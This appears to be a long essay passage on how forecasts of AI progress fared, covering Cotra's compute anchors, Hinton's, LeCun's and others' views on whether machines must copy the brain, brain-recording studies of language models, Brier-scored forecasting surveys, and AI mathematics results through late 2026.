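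Together, Cotra's figures implied that the effective computation behind the best systems would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Cotra had said that she had studied this part of her forecast least. Alexander says that twelve orders of magnitude separate GPT-3 from the goal, which would take about 22 years to cover at the lower rate and about 12 at the higher one. When John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

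Yudkowsky had the direction right, since almost everyone now expects AGI before 2052, but his reasons held up less well. He had suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Language models went far beyond it, though developers also added new kinds of training. Alexander grants that it is early to judge, but he does not think anything since 2020 amounts to the change of method Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky had allowed for both outcomes, because he thought AI would come sooner if neural networks succeeded quickly or if researchers replaced them.

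The lifetime anchor alone has already proved too low. It comes to about 10²⁴ operations, and GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ without matching people at everything. The anchor that assumes tasks lasting a second or so also looks too low, since models that handle much longer tasks still fall short of AGI. But the anchors that were too low and those that were too high roughly cancelled out. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days, hardly changes the date. Cotra's choice of biological anchor therefore mattered much less than the rate she took from a paper about recognising pictures.

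## 2022 to 2026: who revised the forecast and who kept it

Geoffrey Hinton also compared the number of connections in a neural network with the number in a human brain. In early 2023 the comparison helped end his fifty-year belief that networks would work better the more they resembled brains. His best-known figure was not about language, although people often retell his change of mind as the collapse of a forecast about language.

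### What Hinton had predicted

After leaving Google in May 2023, Hinton said he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to The Decoder. That earlier forecast was about intelligence as a whole. He made his forecasts about language in interviews during the previous decade.

In 2014 Geoffrey Hinton said he would be disappointed if, five years later, nothing could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened (KDnuggets, *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*, 2014). By 2019 programs could write a sentence about a short clip, but systems that could answer questions about one in conversation, such as DeepMind's Flamingo, came around 2022. Android Authority reported in May 2015 that he thought Google was "on the brink" of natural conversation and that machines might have a human-like common sense within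 a decade. Conversation took seven more years, but his date for common sense was about right.

Hinton's most pessimistic forecast came in an interview with Robinson, in *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, which the University of Toronto published on 5 December 2016. He said it might be "a very long time" before computers understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people. Google's language model PaLM was explaining jokes in April 2022, less than five and a half years later. In a podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, Hinton said he had always treated that ability as a test of real understanding. He later tried ChatGPT on a joke of his own, "Fox News is an oxy moron". Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, reports that after Hinton pointed out the space in "oxy moron", the program explained that the joke suggested the channel was addictive,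 like the drug OxyContin.

Hinton had underestimated progress, though he had given no year. Explaining a joke is also easier than making one, and he still thought AI was terrible at telling jokes when he described PaLM's effect on him, in a talk covered by Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*.

None of the three forecasts rested on a claim about biology. In the 2016 interview Hinton said he was encouraged that networks loosely inspired by the brain had begun to catch up with people. He said the largest networks that engineers could easily train had about a billion connections, as many as a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and he expected a trillion within five years. A human brain, he said, has about a thousand trillion, but backpropagation might be a better learning rule than the brain's, in which case a trillion might be enough. Google trained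 a network with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, though the network used only a small part of them for each word.

Hinton's recollections are much less consistent than these interviews. He told Rothman he had thought the project might succeed in a century, after his death. In a television interview, which Marcus annotates in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, he said it had taken much longer than he expected. TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever* quotes him as saying, "I didn't think we'd get here in only 40 years." He told the University of Edinburgh that as a student in the 1970s he kept promising he would have results in six months. Each recollection may be true of a different year, but none can be scored as a forecast.

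### Why he changed his mind

Hinton had believed that copying the brain would help, a weaker claim than that machines could not do without it. He told Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that if the brain does not use backpropagation, whatever it uses instead would be an interesting candidate for machines. One reason to look for an alternative was that people seemed to learn from less data. In a November 2020 interview excerpted on Slashdot, he said neural networks did surprisingly well with little data but people did even better.

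In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton was thinking about how to build computers that use less energy by computing with the physics of their hardware, as brains do. He realised that such machines would lose some advantages of digital computers, and decided that ordinary digital networks might already be the better design.

One consideration was how much knowledge GPT-4 held for its size. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports Hinton's estimate that the system behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, at most a hundredth of the brain's roughly 100 trillion. Yet Hinton thought it held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, and he suggested that it might have a much better learning algorithm than people do.

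Hinton was guessing at the model's size, which OpenAI has not published, and his comparison of its knowledge with a person's was an impression. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* describes a talk in which Hinton said the model knew a thousand times as much as a person, and Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying thousands of times as much.

Hinton's other consideration was that digital networks can share what they learn. Engineers can run many copies of one model on different machines and give each copy different text. Each copy computes a change to its connections, and then all of them apply the average change, as he explains in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*. If one copy computes an increase of 0.03 for a connection and another computes a decrease of 0.01, both raise it by 0.01, so each learns from text that only the other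 processed.

People can't copy connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains are wired alike and a strength from one would be useless in another. They have to use sentences instead. A twenty-word sentence takes up about a hundred bytes, while a trillion connections at one byte each take up a trillion bytes, ten billion times as much.

The argument about copies is strong, because developers already train large models this way. The argument about knowledge is weaker, because a model that has read most of the web would know more facts than a person even if its learning method were no better. A person who lives to eighty has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience, so 100 trillion connections come to about 40,000 for every second. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two pieces of text per connection, but that is still vastly more text for its size than a person gets. Hinton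 had pointed out in 2020 that people have many connections and little experience.

Hinton also stopped believing that brains are much better at learning from little data. That was the strongest objection Kokotajlo could construct that met both of his conditions. At an MIT panel in October 2023 (transcribed in CBMM, 2023), Hinton said that people had been comparing what an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network could learn from a few examples. The student's lead on a new task is much smaller against a trained language model. The model has read far more than the student beforehand, but the student does not start from scratch either.

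Hinton still credited neuroscience with the main idea, that a large network of simple units can do complicated things by changing its connections. Neuroscience had also supplied smaller ideas, such as randomly switching off some of a network's units during training, which came from noticing that neurons sometimes fail to fire. But he suspected that engineers had already learned most of what they could from the brain.

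In a 2024 lecture at University College Dublin, he went further and said that machines might well become smarter than people before anybody understands the brain, according to AIM's *AI Likely to Outsmart Us Before We Decode the Brain*. This is almost the reverse of the brain-first forecast, and machines could already use language by then, though nobody yet understood the brain.

Geoffrey Hinton's new forecasts are much shorter than 30 to 50 years. In December 2024 he gave a 50 per cent chance that AI smarter than people would arrive in four to 19 years (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024). In June, Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that AI would outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade. He argued that a model can reason from its own beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of them, and learn from the contradiction without new data.

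### Three other explanations

Demis Hassabis, who sat on the same MIT panel, revised a view that was more directly about the brain. In 2012 he had argued that knowing how the brain forms concepts would let engineers connect words to the world. He told the panel that he had begun to change his mind four or five years earlier, when language models kept improving as they grew. Researchers had expected a machine to need a body, or a simulated world, to learn abstract ideas, but "it just turns out, there is this other way to do it," he said.

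Hassabis compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. Without those fuels, engineers would have had to go straight to nuclear or solar power, and without so much human writing, AI researchers might have had to find a harder method. He added that models also gain some knowledge of the physical world from the ratings people give their answers. On this account, the brain-first argument about language failed because so much text happened to exist, and it could still hold for skills that nobody has written down. He also thought neuroscience might offer ideas about memory, though its influence had probably peaked.

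Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had a longer record of scepticism. In that 1979 book he guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. In a January 2018 *Atlantic* essay he tested Google Translate on a passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". The French version read *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which loses the contrast because *sa* means both "his" and "her". Hofstadter wrote that machines would translate such passages well only when they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people, and that this was extremely far away. He admitted that he was partly expressing a hope.

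In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter was still unimpressed. He wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3, when asked about the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt, had supplied a date. About a year later, he said on the podcast *Game Thinking* that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought that machines could rival people in principle, but the goal had seemed too distant to worry about. He was particularly surprised that thought could come from a network in which signals travel only from input to output, since he had long explained the mind in terms of loops.

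Hawkins had made a similar complaint about the lack of feedback in neural networks. The surprise is a little overstated, because each word a model produces becomes part of its next input, so a loop does run through the text. But nobody had to build the brain's feedback connections. Hofstadter did not come to admire the results, and in July 2023 he published another *Atlantic* essay objecting to GPT-4's imitation of his prose.

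In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that superhuman AI might, for all he knew, be thousands of years away. He later wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that even with hindsight he knew of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. Kurzweil was among the few who did predict it, but Kurzweil's other dates were too precise for Aaronson to believe that his method was sound. Aaronson changed his mind when he saw the evidence, around the time of the pandemic, and went to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He had never based his doubts on the brain, so his case suggests that brain-first reasoning was only one of several reasons people made the same mistake. Valence quotes Hinton, himself a neural network enthusiast, as saying that even enthusiasts in 2010 would not have believed in GPT-4 by 2024.

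### What brain recordings show

Some neuroscientists now use language models to study the brain. Doris Tsao, whose team learned to predict which neurons would fire when a monkey saw a particular face, says in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* that ChatGPT "radically demystifies thinking". Researchers have a standard method for testing whether the brain handles language in a similar way to these models.

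1. People read or listen to a text while a scanner, or electrodes, record the activity at many places in the brain.
2. The researchers run the same text through a language model and copy out the list of numbers that the model computes for each word.
3. For each place in the brain, they look for the weighted sum of those numbers that best fits the recorded activity, using only part of the text.
4. They use that sum to predict the activity for the rest of the text, and measure how well the prediction matches the recording.

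In 2021, Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tested how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings. The largest version of GPT-2 predicted almost all of the explainable variation in scans of people reading sentences. Models that were better at guessing the next word also predicted the recordings better, but scores on other language tasks showed no such relationship.

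The word "explainable" matters because scans are so noisy that one person reading the same sentence twice produces two different signals. If even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only 0.4 with the recordings, a model that reached 0.38 would get 95 per cent of the possible score. It would still account for only about 14 per cent of the variation in the signal (0.38² ≈ 0.14).

In a more detailed study published in 2022, Ariel Goldstein, Uri Hasson and colleagues played a half-hour podcast to nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons. The patients' brain activity carried information about the next word before they heard it, and about 400 milliseconds after a word began, it reflected how surprising the word had been. The researchers argued that people and language models both predict the next word, compare the prediction with what arrives, and represent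 each word according to its context.

Goldstein's group followed this up with two studies in 2025. In one, they recorded four patients during about a hundred hours of ordinary conversation in hospital, and found that numbers taken from the speech recogniser Whisper predicted brain activity both when the patients spoke and when they listened. In the other, they used the podcast again and compared brain activity with successive layers of the largest version of GPT-2. Deeper layers best matched later activity, especially in the brain's main language areas. The order of the model's steps therefore resembled the order of events in the brain over a few hundred milliseconds.

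Many researchers think these results show convergence, with brains and models arriving at similar solutions because they face the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes a study by Fedorenko's team in which the activity of different networks resembled both one another's and the brain's. In an experiment published in 2024, Greta Tuckute, Fedorenko and colleagues went beyond correlation by using GPT-2 to pick sentences that should excite or quieten the brain's language areas. They showed the sentences to new people and got the predicted responses. Another study from Fedorenko's group found that a GPT-2 model trained on only 100 million words, roughly what a child hears in its first ten years, predicted brain activity nearly as well as one trained on far more.

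The other interpretation is that the brain and the language model merely track the same features of the text. In a 2025 paper that extended their work of the year before, Nima Hadidi, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined the recordings Schrimpf had used. Brain scans drift slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar signals. Schrimpf's team had split the sentences at random between fitting and testing, so a test sentence usually had neighbours in the fitting set. With this split, a model based only on how close together the sentences were in time predicted the recordings better than GPT-2. When Hadidi and Feghhi kept neighbouring sentences together, simple features such as sentence length, a word's position in the sentence and the meanings of individual words explained most of what GPT-2 had explained.

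Their criticism weakens the claim that a model predicts almost everything there is to predict. It does less damage to the electrode studies, which measure activity word by word, or to Tuckute's experiment. The evidence so far shows some real overlap between brains and models, but the overlap is probably smaller than the early figures suggested, and nobody has shown that the two share a mechanism. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told Quanta Magazine that comparing them is like "the myopic leading the myopic", because it is hard to see how either one works.

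Each reading weakens a different part of the brain-first argument. If the resemblance is superficial, machines can use language without the brain's mechanism. If it is deep, the machines share something with the brain, but engineers arrived at it by training networks to predict the next word, before anyone had explained it in people. One could still argue in that case that machines had to reproduce the brain to use language, but not that people had to understand the brain first, which was the assumption that justified the distant dates.

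### People who still expect a missing mechanism

Jeff Hawkins has kept his view since 2004 and made it more specific. He now thinks that each of the cortex's many thousands of columns learns complete models of objects by tracking where its input lies on the object as the eye or hand moves. The columns then vote on what the object is. In 2025 his Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Numenta, published tests of software built on this theory. The software learned 77 household objects by moving a sensor over them, and could recognise them from new angles and learn more without forgetting the old ones. That is narrow compared with what a language model can do, but forgetting old material while learning new is a weakness of ordinary neural networks.

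Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He said in January 2025 that within about five years nobody in their right mind would use them as the central part of an AI system, and he left Meta at the end of that year to found a company. He thinks machines need a world model, which predicts what will happen in the physical world so that they can plan. His design predicts a compressed description of the next moment in a video, leaving out details such as the exact movement of leaves.

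LeCun supports this by estimating that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second.

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because vision is much more repetitive than text, with each moment nearly identical to the next. LeCun has also misjudged what text can teach. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains that pushing a table moves the object on it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Within a year, ChatGPT could answer questions like this.

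LeCun's own approach has made progress. In June 2025 Meta reported that a model trained on more than a million hours of video, and then on 62 hours of robot recordings, could plan how to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in rooms it had never seen. It succeeded 65 to 80 per cent of the time. LeCun takes ideas from how children and animals learn, but he does not ask engineers to copy neurons.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of neural networks, bases his case on the study of minds. In a *New York Times* essay of September 2025, he asked researchers to return to cognitive science. He wanted systems that keep an explicit record of the people, things and events in a situation, start with some built-in knowledge of time, space and causes, and combine neural networks with older methods based on symbols and rules. In 2022 he had offered to bet $100,000 that by 2029 machines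 would manage no more than two of five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

In March 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues argued in *The New York Times* that we can learn nothing about human language from language models, because the models learn impossible languages, which no child could learn, as easily as real ones. They also thought such programs might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to people. Language models now explain the sentence correctly. A stroke that June ended Chomsky's public comments, so he has no stated position from 2025 or 2026.

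Researchers have tested Chomsky's claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as human ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on distorted versions of English, for example one in which a marker for the verb always comes exactly four words after it. The models learned these less well than ordinary English. But in 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues tried more languages and more distortions, and found that in most cases a GPT-2 model learned the impossible version just as easily. Chomsky may therefore be right that these networks lack a child's bias towards human languages, but if he is, a machine can use a human language without that bias.

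Among the neuroscientists, Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University comes closest to the old forecast. He told Quanta Magazine that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a human brain does, and that biological detail would play a huge part in making this possible. He is particularly interested in neuromodulators, chemicals that spread through the brain and change how whole circuits behave over seconds or minutes. In 2024 his team found that networks learned better when their units responded at different rates, and in 2025 it proposed that imitating neuromodulators would help networks keep learning. He also admires the brain's energy efficiency, which affects how much energy a machine uses rather than what it can do.

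The science historian Matthew Cobb went further, telling the magazine that networks "do not understand anything" and that a maggot knows things about the world in a way no computer does. No result could count against this claim as he states it, because it is not about what a machine can do. Other people who study brains disagree with both men. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, many recent gains in AI came from moving away from neuroscience, and the Transformer is notable for being powerful and unlike a brain.

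### Where machines stand in December 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against the claim that networks cannot reason without biological detail. In *Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (Terence Tao, November 2026) describes a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, released that month by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Six months after Hinton predicted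 that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within ten years, his estimate already looked too long.

Machines are less reliable at ordinary paid work, though they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models. The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5 per cent.

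Hassabis's point about the supply of text should apply most strongly to physical skill. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks in which they controlled a simulated humanoid. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model that wasn't designed to control a body, but it failed the other 39 even though the simulation was simpler than a real kitchen.

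Most people who expect a missing mechanism have not said what would change their minds. The tests in this table follow from their arguments.

| Claim | Result that would count against it | Nearest result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins: intelligence needs models of objects, learned by moving and sensing | A robot without such models learns to handle a strange object after a few touches | Language models can steer a simulated humanoid, which tests control more than learning |
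| LeCun: language models will lose their central place by about 2030 | The leading systems of 2030 still have language models at their centre | They do so now |
| Marcus: networks need explicit symbols and built-in knowledge | A network without symbolic tools reasons reliably through long, unfamiliar problems | AI has produced long original proofs, but a proof checker is a symbolic tool |
| Chomsky: networks learn impossible languages as easily as real ones | Networks find impossible languages harder across many languages | The experiments disagree |
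| Ramaswamy: reasoning, and learning throughout life, need biological detail | Ordinary networks do both | They reason well, but learning throughout life remains weak |

Musser (2024) had already noted the last of these weaknesses in *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, which observed that language models had outdone most researchers' expectations but could not keep learning after training. Agents now partly get around this by writing notes and reading them later, which leaves their parameters unchanged. Ramaswamy will have been right about the mechanism if engineers solve the problem with something like neuromodulators, but if they solve it with longer notes, he will have mistaken the brain's method for a necessary one.

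## Scored forecasts: errors in both directions

Most of the forecasts described so far are well known because they turned out badly. Such a selection makes forecasters look worse than they were, and can make their errors seem to run in one direction. Since 2016 several groups have asked large numbers of people questions tied to specific dates, published the answers and compared them with what happened. Few respondents gave reasons, so their answers are better evidence of informed people's accuracy in predicting AI than of the accuracy of brain-first reasoning.

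### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The 2022 survey drew 738 replies. The third, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), widened the pool to six conferences and journals and drew 2,778 replies.

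Each respondent judged only a few tasks, so the date for a task may come from as few as 24 people in the 2016 survey, or about 250 in the 2023 one. Half the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The surveyors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50 per cent.

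| Task | Survey | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an amateur who is fluent in both languages | 2016 | 2024 | Language models did this for widely used languages by about 2023 |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a near-perfect score on a past paper in 2025 |
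| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2016 | 2059 | 2026 at the latest |
| The same | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 at the latest |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2016 | 2022 | Researchers in 2023 still expected it to lie ahead |

The researchers of 2016 had not seen a Transformer, yet their forecasts were off by only about a year for translation and three years for essays. They expected machine translation within eight years, so few of them can have thought it had to wait for a distant science of the brain. The pessimism about language that runs through this history was therefore not typical of people who trained neural networks, at least by then.

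Their forecasts for mathematics were much worse. In 2023 they expected machines to take 27 years to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, and it took less than three. The wording makes the error slightly larger, because a task counted as feasible once one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. A problem solved in September 2026 may therefore have been feasible some months earlier.

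*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers gave even odds that a machine would write a *New York Times* fiction bestseller by 2034. It lists the 2016 answer as 2059, though the original report has 2049, so in three years the date moved either 25 or 15 years earlier. In the same survey, the date for machines outperforming people at everything moved later, from 2062 to 2076. Researchers could evidently become more impressed with machine writing while growing less hopeful about general intelligence.

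AI Impacts found the reverse a few years later. The date its surveys gave for general intelligence barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT had appeared. But in 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put general intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, even though the two questions are logically equivalent. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year revision, so wording alone can shift such a forecast by more than a decade, however well the forecasters understand AI.

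Neither survey asked whether machines must wait for neuroscience. The closest question, from 2023, was about what had driven progress over the previous decade. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, falling computing costs, larger datasets, funding and better algorithms. On average, respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and less effort or fewer new algorithms the least. That is closer to Kokotajlo's emphasis on engines than to the view that some missing insight was holding the field back.

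### Probabilities and the Brier score

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, some of them experts in subjects such as AI and climate change and others superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. Four of these concerned tests of AI: MATH, a set of school competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; QuALITY, questions about long passages; and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance.

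A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened. If *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it does not, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters, who had said 2.3 per cent, score (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, and the experts, who had said 8.6 per cent, score (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84. Somebody who answered 50 per cent to every question would score 0.25. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. A person who believes the chance is *q* but says *p* should expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. An expert who believed 8.6 per cent could expect a score of 0.079 by reporting that figure and 0.086 by reporting zero.

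The same sum works for all four results, treating each as a yes-or-no question.

| Result | Superforecasters | Score | Experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both groups did far worse than coin flips on the AI questions. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures a 1 in 500 chance. They were not independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four.

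Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both comfortably beat members of the public. On climate technology, both groups expected too much rather than too little. The superforecasters' median estimate was that plants which filter carbon dioxide from the air would capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The plants captured about 0.01 million. The institute also compared individuals with two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other extending the current trend, and individuals could not beat either. The median of everybody's answers was more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

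Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had been similarly surprised a year earlier. In 2021 he paid for a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four AI tests for each June from 2022 to 2025. On one of the tests, MATH, the best score was then about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected roughly 13 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025, and Steinhardt thought their 2025 figure surprisingly high. The actual score in June 2022 was about 50 per cent, nearly the level they had expected three years later. On another test, which measures how well image-recognition systems resist images altered to fool them, scores rose more slowly than the forecasters predicted.

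Forecasts that an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad rose sharply in two years as people saw newer models, and they rose before any AI had won the medal. On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* traded at 45 per cent at some point after September 2024, when OpenAI released a model trained to reason at length. That forecast scores 0.30, which is still worse than a coin flip but far better than the forecasts from 2022.

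### The mathematics of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute later set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which repeatedly surveys the same people. Its second round, in August and September 2025, asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers answers from 277 experts, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their median for 2040 as 60 per cent. Sarma and colleagues give the lower and upper quartiles as 30 and 81 per cent.

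OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes less than a year after that round closed. On the question as asked, the median expert gets a Brier score of (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16, an expert at the upper quartile 0.04, and one at the lower quartile 0.49. The experts' main error was about timing, which a Brier score on a distant deadline doesn't measure. Their scores would be the same if the proof had come in December 2039.

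An AI system can also reach a milestone without resolving the forecasting question about it. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035. The question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review, so a computer-checked proof on a company's website would not settle it.

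Later events showed that the result was not a fluke. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Each problem took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours' use of a ChatGPT model that the public could buy. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6 per cent of them. The company did not say which problems its agents had failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

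*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post published on 2 December, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. This is a better measure of progress than a list of successes chosen by the company that achieved them. Mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four. The pace rose at least seventyfold, from at most 31 in 34 years to 32 in half a year.

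djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The share for OpenAI's October papers is similar, at 78 of 372. Some mathematicians had suspected that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a machine can search for by trying many cases.

The surveys look badly wrong against these numbers. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave machines about even odds of solving one problem of this class by 2050, and predicted nearly as late a date for ordinary journal theorems. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* reports that Terence Tao, one of the most admired living mathematicians, said in an October 2026 interview that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on 20 November, working with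 an unreleased Claude model. Yudkowsky, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, said that forecasters were still predicting 2035 a week before the proof.

Tao knew far more mathematics than most forecasters and had worked with AI systems for years. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto and a prominent sceptic, had already conceded a large bet on the subject in August, according to Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*. Nobody in this group based their arguments on the brain. Expert pessimism about a machine ability can be decades out for reasons unrelated to biology, so brain-first reasoning may not explain every failure in this history.

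### Machines that came late

Overestimates of progress are just as old. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess forecast was almost thirty years early, and by most mathematicians' standards the theorem took decades longer still. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he said the magazine had misquoted him.

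Simon and Newell thought that intelligence consisted of manipulating symbols by rules, which computers could already do, and that the brain's physical workings did not matter. They were right that machines did not need to copy the brain, but their forecasts were wrong by decades, which shows that someone can have good reasons to reject the brain-first premise without knowing when intelligent machines will arrive.

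Geoffrey Hinton made his best-known overestimate in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than when he said it. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. Programs had become good at spotting particular conditions in particular kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and handle unusual cases. In 2016 Hinton also thought it might be a very long time before computers understood jokes, which turned out to be too pessimistic.

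Driverless cars produced many more failed forecasts. In August 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels for a taxi service by 2021, and in 2022 it closed Argo AI, the company it had backed to make the software. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, and in 2025 it was operating in several American cities. A forecaster who had predicted only that a car could drive itself around a city would have been roughly right.

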